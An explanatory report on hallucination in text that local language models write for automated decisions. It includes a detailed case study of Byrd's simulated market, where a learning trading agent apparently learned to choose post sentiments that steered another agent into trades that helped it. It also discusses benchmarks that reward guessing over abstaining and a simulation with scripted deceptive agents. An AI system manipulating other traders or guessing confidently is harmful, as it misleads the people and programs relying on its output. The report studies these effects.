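# Hallucination and Misread Context in Text That Local Language Models Generate for Automated Decisions

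## Local models, generated text and the systems that act on it

A local language model is a text-generating program that users download and run on their own hardware, usually a laptop or a desktop computer with a graphics card. Local models usually have about 1 to 30 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that store what the model has learned. People use these models to chat and write code, but also to turn data into text in bulk. For example, a model might turn a log of orders into a social media post, a table of sales into a paragraph, or a phone call into a three-line summary. Often no person reads the result, and another program acts on it, perhaps by placing a trade or routing a complaint.

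Errors in such text can be hard to spot. The model may add a detail that appears nowhere in the data or garble one that does, and the sentence usually still reads well. How much damage follows depends partly on the model and partly on who or what acts on the text.

### How a model turns data into text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The user supplies a prompt containing an instruction and source data, which are the records, numbers or documents that the text should describe. From the prompt, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. (Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, has a vocabulary of about 202,000 tokens, according to Meta's documentation page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*.) The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces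 figures the same way, with no separate step that copies them from the data. If ten orders in the prompt add up to 120 shares, "120" appears only because the prompt has made it the likely continuation.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the picking is. If token i has the score z_i and the temperature is T, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only two numbers are in the running, and at temperature 1 the right one has a probability of 90% and the wrong one 10%. At temperature 0.5 the wrong number drops to about 1.2%. At temperature 2 it rises to 25%. Users can also switch the lottery off and always take the top token, which engineers call greedy decoding. That makes the output repeatable, but it does not make it right: if the wrong number has the higher score, greedy decoding produces it every time.

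Meta recommends a temperature of 1.0 for Muse Glimmer. *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, which makes tools for local models, lists 1.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B when the model reasons before answering and 0.7 when it does not. These are general-purpose defaults, and someone who mainly wants figures copied correctly might well choose a lower temperature.

### Why people run models locally, and on what

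Anyone can download an open-weight model, though some are far too large for a home computer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Users can run and modify these models, but they generally cannot look up what data the models were trained on.

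One reason to run a model locally is privacy, since customer records or medical notes never have to leave the building. Another is that the model can work without a network connection. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, it argued that most deployments still rely on a cloud service and a connection, Verdict reported. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal.

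Cost is probably the main attraction of local models for bulk text. Cloud providers charge by the token, while a local model costs electricity once the hardware is in place. Meta measured about 75 tokens a second for Muse Glimmer on a high-end consumer graphics card without acceleration techniques, or roughly 6.5 million tokens a day. Much of that is reasoning generated before each answer, but the rest is enough for thousands of short posts. Simulations with many characters also become affordable. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a single offline MacBook ran all 20 villagers of a small pixel town.

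Quantisation, which stores each weight at lower precision, makes this possible on ordinary machines. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB for the weights alone, more than any consumer graphics card holds. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so a model quantised to four bits rounds its weights coarsely, usually in small groups that each have their own scale. According to Unsloth, Qwen3.8-27B needs 56 GB of memory at 16 bits and 16 to 19 GB at four bits.

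The rounding reduces accuracy, though apparently not by much. Meta reports an average loss of 1.0% across 15 common benchmarks for its 17 GB build of Muse Glimmer, and 0.2% for a slightly larger one. That average could hide a bigger loss on one particular skill, such as copying numbers faithfully out of a prompt. Some newer models leave users little to round. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, trained most of the weights of its Inkling 2 Mini in a 4-bit format from the start.

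Inkling 2 Mini came out on November 20, 2026. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) compares it with Muse Glimmer, Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4, a fair sample of its laptop-size competitors. Research lags a little behind these releases. For example, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemma 4, the older Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is open-weight but too big for most desktop computers. In the table below, the memory figures for the first three models come from Unsloth, Meta and Thinking Machines. The rest are calculated at half a byte per parameter, and a working system needs a few gigabytes more.

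| Model | Parameters | Memory at about 4 bits | Hardware that should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 16–19 GB | One good consumer graphics card, or a Mac with 24 GB |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 17–20 GB | A graphics card with 24 or 32 GB |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 GB | A Mac with 32 GB or more |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | about 15 GB, weights only | A graphics card with 24 GB |
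| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 billion | about 5 GB, weights only | A graphics card with 8 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | about 60 GB, weights only | A server card with 80 GB |

The Mac figure for Inkling 2 Mini is from Ollama's *inkling-2-mini*, the model's page in a popular download library.

Inkling 2 Mini runs its middle layers three times for every token, which improves its reasoning. But Thinking Machines found that the extra passes did not improve results on tests of factual knowledge, because the number of facts a model stores depends mostly on its total number of parameters. When a small local model needs information that is not in its prompt, it therefore has fewer stored facts to draw on than a large cloud model would.

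### What counts as a hallucination

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of hallucination as generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The word has since come to cover false statements about the world as well, whether or not the prompt held any source. Here it has that wider sense and means content that the source data do not support or that is false of the world. A fabrication is a hallucination that supplies a specific detail, such as a number, a name or an event, that the data do not contain. A misreading of context is a wrong statement about something that the data do contain. Faithfulness is agreement with the source data, whether or not the data are true.

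An invented example helps to keep these apart. A program gives a local model the morning's orders for a made-up company, Velden Paper, and asks for a short post about the trading. There are ten orders, all of them to sell, for 10, 15, 5, 20, 10, 10, 15, 5, 20 and 10 shares. That is 120 shares in total. It is also true, though nowhere in the prompt, that Velden Paper cut its dividend last month. The model might produce any of these posts:

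| Post | Agrees with the orders? | True of the world? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten small sell orders for Velden Paper this morning, 120 shares in all." | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| "A pension fund just dumped 5,000 shares of Velden Paper." | No | No | Fabrication |
| "Buyers are moving into Velden Paper, with ten orders this morning." | No, it reverses them | No | Misreading of context |
| "Ten small sell orders for Velden Paper, which cut its dividend last month." | Only in part | Yes | True addition |

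The fabricated post is not far-fetched: in one simulated stock market a local model wrote of a 10,000-share sale that never took place.

Strictly speaking, the dividend post is also a fabrication, because it reports a specific event that the data do not contain, although the dividend cut did happen. Anyone who has only the list of orders cannot distinguish it from the claim about the pension fund. Ji and colleagues call such content extrinsic hallucination, meaning output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and they accept that it can be correct and even useful. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the post about buyers does. In one of their examples, a basketball table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses. Writing "18-4" is intrinsic because it contradicts the table, while adding that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic because the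 table has no column for recent results.

Definitions of hallucination differ, so two studies could use the same word but count the same output differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that conflicts with the training data or with reality. The dividend post would not count under that definition. Kochelka and colleagues use "hallucination" even more narrowly, for unsupported information only, and count reversed or mistaken relations separately.

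Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle this by asking evaluators to declare their assumptions. An evaluator has to specify what counts as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence if two disagree. A text then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those assumptions. Claims can also be unknown, which does not count as hallucination. In the pension fund example, the claim that 5,000 shares were sold is false if the ten orders are the complete record of the morning, but unknown if they are only a sample. So whoever builds such a system needs to decide whether to treat the data in the prompt as complete.

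Liu and colleagues also give an example of misreading. A company reports revenue of $2.1 billion, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the summary says it exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. A check that only looked for numbers missing from the source would miss the error, because the revenue figure is correct.

Factuality, or truth about the world, can conflict with faithfulness to the input. Kochelka and colleagues gave models small sets of facts to put into sentences, and made some of the facts deliberately false. One set dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote 1620, the correct year, despite an instruction to preserve every value exactly. The same behavior would be harmful where the data are right and the model's knowledge is out of date, as with a price or a chief executive that changed last week.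 Ji and colleagues note that tolerance for hallucination is very low in data-to-text generation, the writing of prose from tables and records, because faithfulness is the point of the task.

A related idea, grounding, is how far the content of the text depends on the source data. A model that described every morning as quiet, with a few small sellers, would be faithful on the morning described above, but only by luck. One can test for grounding by changing the ten sell orders to buy orders and seeing whether the post changes too.

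### Three routes from text to a decision

In the shortest route, a program reads the post and acts on it as soon as it appears. For example, a trading rule might sell whenever a post reports a sale of more than 1,000 shares. The faithful post would not trigger this rule, but the post with the pension fund would. The misreading would trigger a rule that buys when posts mention buyers. Even the true addition can cause trouble if the system already gets dividend news from another feed and counts it twice. Verdict mentions function calling among the uses that Meta lists for Muse Glimmer. In function calling, the model's output is a command that another program executes, so a wrong number in the output makes the action wrong too.

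Generated text can also become training data. For example, someone might have a local model write 50,000 labelled posts, then use them to train a classifier that makes decisions for months. Scattered errors in the posts may partly cancel out, but consistent ones will not. If the model regularly describes small sales as large ones, the classifier learns that small sales look like that. The original orders may no longer be available by then, since a training set usually holds only the text and its label. Training on another model's output is ordinary practice. Constantin reports that Thinking Machines retrained Inkling 2 Mini itself on a trillion tokens from a larger internal model.

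Errors take longest to affect a decision when the generated text is stored first. A summary goes into a patient's file or a customer's account, and a person or a program consults it later. Ji and colleagues warn that hallucinations in a summary of a patient's information form can put the patient at risk. Once the summary is in the file, it becomes source data, so a second model can describe it faithfully and still pass on something false.

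On all of these routes, an automated reader is less able than a person to check the same text. Someone who reads that a pension fund has dumped 5,000 shares of a small paper company can find it odd and look at the order book. A program that receives only the post cannot make that check. It may also have no way to flag the post as doubtful, because a classifier assigns every input to one of its labels, which include "this looks made up" only if a designer added it. Using a second language model as the reader gives limited help. It can express suspicion, but without the orders it can judge only whether the post is plausible, and a false report of this kind can be plausible because pension funds do sell shares.

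Human readers are a limited safeguard, though. Ji and colleagues note that hallucinated text is hard to catch at first glance, and a person skimming hundreds of posts will not check each one against the order book. A program can at least check every post, provided that its designer passes it the source data along with the text.

Some failures produce no text at all. Meta's documentation describes one that occurs when a server handles several requests at once and splits the available context, the amount of text the model can process, between them. Muse Glimmer reasons at length, so a request can use up its share before the model reaches an answer. The request then returns nothing, with no error message and nothing in the logs. A person would notice a blank post, but a program that counts mentions of selling would record zero, as it would on a calm morning.

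## Case report: invented share volumes in a simulated stock market

The invented sale of 10,000 shares comes from a study of market manipulation, not hallucination. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College in Maine, investigated whether a trading program that could also post on social media would learn to mislead other traders for profit. Byrd needed many posts, so two small local models wrote them from real market data. Another program then traded on the posts, and no person read them first.

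### From orders to posts

The data were the complete record of orders on the Nasdaq exchange, timed to the nanosecond. An order is an offer to buy or sell some number of shares, and it does not always lead to a trade. Byrd used five trading days of orders for each of eight companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, and for one exchange-traded fund. A simulated exchange replayed the orders while trading programs added their own.

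To build the social media feed, Byrd's software picked 100 orders a minute at random and looked up the ten orders before each one. Each batch of ten went into a prompt for Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. Byrd used the versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which are small even for local models. The models generated over 500,000 posts before the simulations began, and another 150,000 during the simulations for the learning trader, the program whose behavior Byrd wanted to study.

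Byrd used three prompts:

| Posts | Role given to the model | Who chose the sentiment | Further instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst posts, made in advance | Opinionated stock analyst | The model itself | Pay attention to the orders |
| Day trader posts, made in advance | Opinionated day trader | Byrd's software, from the direction of the next real order | Base the opinion on the orders |
| The learning trader's posts | Opinionated stock analyst | The learning trader | Pay attention to the orders, add knowledge of the company's products, management or competition, and leave out individual trade quantities |

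All three prompts ask for an opinion, and none limits the model to what the orders show. With the day trader prompt, the tone depends on the next order, not on the ten orders shown. If those ten are all purchases and the next order is a sale, the model has to write something gloomy about a run of buying.

Ten orders are also very little to base an opinion on, since in a stock as busy as Apple they can arrive within a second. One sample analyst post describes a "buying frenzy" around $223.50 and increasing volume. The ten orders might show a cluster of purchases at that price, but they can hardly show a rise in volume, which requires comparison with an earlier period.

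### The faulty posts

Byrd reports two errors, both noticed during "casual inspection" of the posts. The first is in a post about Apple complaining of a string of sell orders between $223.58 and $223.64 and a suspected pump and dump, a scheme in which someone talks up a share to sell it at a higher price. The post also describes "10,000 shares being unloaded in a matter of minutes", but according to Byrd, nobody sold 10,000 shares around that time.

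This is a fabrication in the strict sense, because Byrd had the full order record and could tell that the figure was false, not just unsupported by the prompt. Byrd attributes the post to the learning trader, whose prompt barred individual trade quantities. The model may not have technically broken that rule, since 10,000 reads as a total for several trades, but the rule still did not keep an invented quantity out of the text.

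The second post describes heavy selling of Apple at three prices and calls it a bull trap, a brief rise that lures in buyers before the price falls. Its supposed writer is "shorting big time" and waiting for "the inevitable price bounce". A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, so a bounce would cost this writer money. Byrd accepts that a person might see a bull trap in concentrated selling and go short, but calls it illogical to do so while expecting the price to rise. The post is a misreading of context because its conclusion contradicts its premise. A program that only checked the post's numbers against the orders could miss this error.

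A third post has problems that Byrd does not discuss. The paper prints it as a sample of what the learning trader produced after choosing a very high sentiment. The post describes several sell orders at about $229 as a sign that investors are confident in Apple, and it promotes a coming iPhone with an A16 chip. Apple introduced that chip in 2022, but its shares did not reach $229 until 2024. Byrd asked for product knowledge in this prompt, and the model supplied some that was about two years old. It is unclear whether the model misread the sell orders or described them favorably because the prompt required an extremely positive tone.

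### How a post becomes a trade

The reader of these posts was a simple program that Byrd calls the sentiment agent. About once a minute it received a random sample of the posts that had appeared since its last turn. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that classifies text, labelled each post positive, neutral or negative and attached a confidence between 0 and 1. For each label l, the agent then added up the confidences:

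h(l) = Σ c_p, summed over the posts p that carry the label l

The label with the highest total became the current sentiment, and the agent traded on the assumption that the price would soon move the same way. Byrd does not explain what happened when neutral had the highest total.

Suppose the agent receives five posts, and the first four give totals of 1.50 for positive, 0.90 for negative and 0.65 for neutral. The fifth post decides the outcome. All the numbers here are made up, but the rule is Byrd's:

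| Fifth post | Label and confidence | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and calm: "Ten small sell orders, 120 shares in all." | Neutral, 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.90 | Buy |
| Invented and alarmed: "10,000 shares dumped in minutes!" | Negative, 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 1.85 | Sell |
| Faithful and gloomy: "Nothing but sellers this morning, not a good sign." | Negative, 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.65 | 1.60 | Sell |
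| Invented and calm: "10,000 shares were sold this morning." | Neutral, 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.90 | Buy |

The rule uses only the text's tone and discards the share figure. The invented sell-off turns a purchase into a sale, but so does the gloomy post, which invents nothing. The calm report of 10,000 shares is as false as the alarmed one, yet it doesn't change the decision. Replacing 10,000 with 200 would matter only if it changed RoBERTa's label or confidence. Because that confidence measures how strongly RoBERTa classifies the text as negative, regardless of whether the text is true, an emphatic fabrication can affect the decision more than a careful, accurate sentence.

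In this example, the fifth post reverses the decision only if it adds more than 0.60 to the negative total. No confidence exceeds 1, so one extra negative post can overturn a positive lead of less than 1. If an accurate version of the post would have been positive, the error also removes that post's confidence from the positive total, and can overturn a lead of almost 2. With a hundred posts that mostly agreed, a single error would rarely matter. A model that habitually exaggerated selling would be a bigger problem. Byrd does not report how many posts the agent received at each turn, so we don't know how easily an error could have reversed its actual decisions.

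A wrong number does more damage in systems that trade on the number itself. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a client emails an order for 234,000 Tesla shares and a model reads it as an order for $234,000 worth. At an illustrative price of $300, the client would end up with 780 shares.

Even faithful posts might not have made the sentiment agent a good trader. Byrd notes that the agent's assumption about sentiment and momentum, although common among retail traders on Reddit, may not be valid. In a student project that Byrd supervised, Jorgensen scored Reddit posts from the GameStop short squeeze, when the share price shot up, and found that sentiment trailed the price, so a program that traded on such posts would be reacting to moves that had already happened.

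### Results of the four backtests

A backtest runs a trading strategy against past market data. Byrd ran four: the learning trader alone, the sentiment agent alone, both in the same market without posts from the trader, and both in the same market with its posts.

The learning trader used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favor those that earn more reward. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Roughly every 30 seconds, it produced one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another, from −1 to 1, for its sentiment. It could hold at most 1,000 shares, long or short. Byrd first gave Llama the sentiment number with an explanation of the scale, but the results were inconsistent. The final version converted the number into words such as "extremely negative".

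The averages below weight the nine symbols equally. The last column shows the standard deviation of daily results for the least and most volatile symbols.

| Backtest | Program | Average daily result | Standard deviation, by symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader alone | Learning trader | $518.11 | $287 to $2,933 |
| Sentiment agent alone | Sentiment agent | $10.91 | $20 to $128 |
| Both, no posts from the trader | Learning trader | $532.87 | $262 to $2,508 |
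| | Sentiment agent | −$17.30 | $23 to $203 |
| Both, with posts from the trader | Learning trader | $803.04 | $267 to $2,713 |
| | Sentiment agent | −$19.75 | $27 to $205 |

Byrd's text gives $532.87 as the average for the trader alone, but the results for the individual symbols average about $518. The larger figure matches the figure for the run in which both programs traded without posts from the trader, so it is probably a mistake. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two joint runs.

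The trader's profits come from the same hour of market data it had trained on. On a later half hour of the same day, the solo trader's average profit fell to $20.29. Byrd was not trying to beat the market and considered this acceptable. The sentiment agent did not learn. On its own it lost money on average in five of the nine symbols, and without Tesla its average profit would have been about $2 a day.

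The main result is that the learning trader's average profit was about 50% higher in the joint run where it could post than in the one where it could not, with gains in seven of nine symbols. The sentiment agent's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to choose sentiments that pushed the sentiment agent into trades that helped the trader, although its only objective was to maximize its reward.

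The 14% change amounts to only $2.45 a day, and Amazon accounts for all of it. When the trader was posting, the sentiment agent did slightly better in five of the nine symbols, and its average loss across the eight symbols other than Amazon shrank from $16.90 to $12.45.

The 50% gain is more substantial, at $270 a day, but the results varied a great deal. Each joint run had 180 trials, four for each combination of stock and day. A rough calculation from the published spreads, treating the trials as independent, gives a standard error (the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce) of nearly $200 for the $270 gain and about $14 for the $2.45 loss. Comparing the same stock on the same day across the two runs might give a clearer answer, but Byrd reports no significance test.

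The source of the $270 is also unclear, since the sentiment agent lost only $2.45 more. Byrd attributes the gain to the trader using the sentiment agent to move prices. In that case, most of the gain would come at the expense of the replayed orders, and a full position of 1,000 shares would need a favorable move of 27 cents. This is plausible, but a run in which the trader posted random sentiments would have tested it directly.

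### Manipulation and accidental error

None of these results measures the harm caused by hallucination. When the learning trader chose "extremely positive" and Llama wrote an extremely positive post, Llama followed its prompt. Any harm to the sentiment agent came from a tone that the trader had selected because it was profitable. But Llama invented the 10,000-share figure, which nobody had selected.

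Comparing the runs cannot separate the effect of the errors from the effect of the posts' tone. Every run that included the sentiment agent also gave it the posts made in advance, with any errors they contained. The last run added the learning trader's posts, which introduced new errors and a deliberately chosen tone at the same time. To isolate the effect of the errors, Byrd would have needed to run the sentiment agent twice on the same hours, once with the posts as Llama wrote them and once with the unsupported claims corrected, but the study did not include this test. Correcting every invented share count might have left almost all of the trades unchanged, because the corrected posts might have had the same tone.

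Byrd did not count the errors either. He offers two faulty posts, out of roughly 650,000, as illustrations from a casual look, so the true error rate could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Checking a modest random sample would have narrowed this down a lot. For example, if someone had checked 400 random posts against the orders and found 40 with invented figures, the estimate would have been 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points.

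Such a rate would still have applied mainly to this setup. Byrd asked very small models for opinionated posts, and sometimes for facts from outside the data. He does not say which of the two models wrote which posts. A prompt that asked for a plain summary of ten orders might produce far fewer inventions. Benchmark results for the same two models, covered next, are a better guide to how they handle supplied text.

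The study shows that this kind of error occurs in a working pipeline and that nothing in the pipeline would stop it. The software had access to the real orders when it built each prompt, but it passed only the finished posts to the sentiment agent.

### Later work

Byrd has continued to study market manipulation. A second paper, *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (Byrd, 2025), appeared at a conference on AI in finance in Singapore in November 2025. According to the research page at Bowdoin College, the wider project investigates how trading programs might learn improper or unlawful behavior when told to maximize profit.

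Byrd has also released minABIDES, a simulator that could make a follow-up on errors easier. *Multi-Agent Market Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning with High-Frequency Historical Order Streams* (Byrd, 2025) describes the simulator, which uses under a thousand lines of open-source code to replay Nasdaq orders and let programs trade against them. Users can configure a learning trader to output a sentiment as well as a trade. But the simulator does not come with a sentiment agent, so anyone repeating the experiment with corrected posts would have to rebuild it and obtain the market data.

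*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) measured unsupported claims in the reasons that language models gave for their trades over 52 decision steps. Its automatic score flagged claims about outside events with no basis in the prompt, statements that contradicted the direction of the price data, high confidence on weak evidence, and assurances of "no risk" after earlier failures. With a separate layer of risk controls, one model averaged 0.147 and another 0.019. Without the controls, they averaged 0.179 and 0.090. The paper attributes the weak link between unsupported text and failed trades to the controls, which filtered or trimmed many of the unsupported decisions first. The sample is small, and the scored text was the models' own reasoning, whereas Byrd's posts were written for another program to read.

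Risk controls on trades might not catch a false post. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Says Yes*, put ten agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 into a simulated exchange, with roles such as promoter, insider and retail trader. In half of the runs, a checking program could block an agent's proposed trades but not its messages. The deception was scripted, because the prompts told some agents to promote a token and plan an exit. Still, the program would not have blocked an accidental falsehood either, and other agents could have acted on it with trades that looked ordinary.

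Researchers continue to build simulated markets in which a language model is prompted to write posts and prompted again to judge their mood. In *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (November 2026), a model writes forum posts of 15 to 30 words, and a second prompt has a model play an impulsive retail trader who reads them. Unlike the prompt for Byrd's sentiment agent, the trader's prompt also includes the day's trading volume and a measure of the balance between buyers and sellers, both calculated by ordinary code, so an invented sell-off would appear next to figures that might contradict it. However, the prompt also instructs the model to give its immediate instinct without analyzing or thinking.

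## Theory: why models invent details and how errors reach a decision

The best-developed theory of hallucination covers facts that a model has to recall from its training. Byrd's models were describing ten orders given in the prompt, so the theory explains only some of their errors, and its assumptions show which ones. Ordinary statistics explains most of how an error in the text then affects a decision.

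### Facts that appear only once in training

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often a model would produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. They studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and considered only arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor should rate "sandwich" as likely after "tuna", but a program that writes text from the same probabilities will describe many lunches that never happened.

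The rate depends on how much the training text left out, and Alan Turing devised a way to estimate that. Suppose a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species that turned up only once. The chance that the next bird is a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in fresh text from the same source will be absent from the training text.

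The argument also needs the model to be calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. (A calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.) Such a model reproduces the overall mix of its source, so roughly 20% of its birthday statements will go beyond what it saw in training. With 365 dates to choose from, almost all of those will be wrong. In Kalai and Vempala's simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

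hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n

Here M is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, F is the number of facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. The third term is tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the last term is about 0.02 percentage points for a billion documents.

That floor does not apply to facts that the training text repeats, or to facts that follow a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that it therefore does not explain invented article titles, since most real titles appear many times. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause.

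Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that within this framework hallucination depends almost entirely on how much probability a model puts on statements outside its training text. If a model keeps producing new statements, more training data alone will not eliminate the false ones. This result may not carry over to data-to-text generation, even though every post about this morning's orders is a new statement. It assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and a prompt that contains the orders rules most of them out.

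The formula is not suitable for forecasting. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tried to fit exact coefficients to it, but the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data. They therefore drew conclusions only about the direction of the relationship. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating a model so that it put more probability on facts it had learned well.

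### Writing a statement and judging one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They compared writing a true statement with an easier task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. In their imaginary test, half of the statements are true ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Without prompts, the result is

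err ≥ 2 err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, err_test is the share of test statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts and their true probability.

A model can fail the test by accepting an error or by rejecting a true statement. An error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model also writes that error fairly often. If it rejects true statements, calibration implies that a similar share of its output falls among the statements it rejects. Valid statements can contribute at most |V|/|E| to that share, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so the rest must be errors. Adding the two cases gives the formula.

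Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, so the model rejects them all, including the right one, which makes up half of the test. The model therefore misjudges half of the test, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

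From this, Kalai and colleagues derive the result about facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts corrections from this floor that shrink as the training set grows. For birthdays, the floor is about 19% after a billion training examples and about 8% after a million, both before subtracting δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to the share of facts seen once, so the floor cannot be much higher.

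Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. If it were large, the model could improve its predictions by scaling some probabilities up or down, and training would probably have done that already. But GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining, was less so after reinforcement learning. The local models that people download for writing tasks have usually had further training after pretraining, so the floor may not apply to them.

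Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", would never hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination is inevitable. It lists all possible models and constructs a "truth" that differs from each model's answer on at least one input. The proof of its stronger claim, that every model makes infinitely many errors, does not work as printed, because it uses k mod (k + 1) to cycle through the models, which always equals k. A better numbering would fix the proof. But a truth constructed to contradict every model provides very little evidence about whether a model can report ten share orders correctly.

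### Why guessing pays

Hallucination persists even though developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better whenever there is any chance of being right. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

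OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below, added here, subtracts one point for each error.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Accuracy score | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 |

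The model with almost three times as many errors comes out slightly ahead on accuracy.

A penalty for errors can make guessing worse than abstaining. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an error loses L points and abstaining earns zero. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the penalty in each question so that a model can adjust to it.

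Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models that were then among the strongest, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Over 4,326 questions, this reduced every model's errors but also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use this method.

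This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering instead of abstaining, but do not separate them empirically. Comparing the two OpenAI models in the table does little to separate them, because the models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess.

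In text written for another program, leaving a detail out is the equivalent of saying "I don't know." Byrd's prompts didn't encourage this, and all of them required an opinion. The penalty formula still applies, but L now depends on the decision that follows. If a false detail in a post does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the post should include the detail only when it is more than 75% likely to be true. A model can't calculate this threshold if the prompt doesn't mention the harm a false detail would do.

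### From recalled facts to supplied data

Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors about a document in its prompt, because one can compare the output with the document and discard the mistakes. In Byrd's case, a few lines of code could have added up the ten orders, so the theorem does not imply that Llama's figure of 10,000 shares was unavoidable.

The table below goes through the assumptions behind the floor. The right-hand column is a judgment about the case of the ten orders.

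| Assumption | If it fails | Posts about ten orders |
|---|---|---|
| The training text contains no errors | More hallucination | Fails for any model trained on web text |
| The facts are arbitrary | No floor for facts that a rule determines | Fails for the total or the direction of the orders, but holds for who sold and why |
| False statements far outnumber true ones | A lower floor | Holds, since there is one right total and no end of wrong ones |
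| The model is calibrated | The model can avoid errors, for instance by abstaining | Doubtful after further training |
| No unseen fact stands out as likely | Good guesses become possible | Holds for names and motives in a little-known company |
| Prompts in use resemble those in training | More hallucination | Probably fails, because few web pages pair order logs with posts |
| There is one way to state each fact | More hallucination | Fails |

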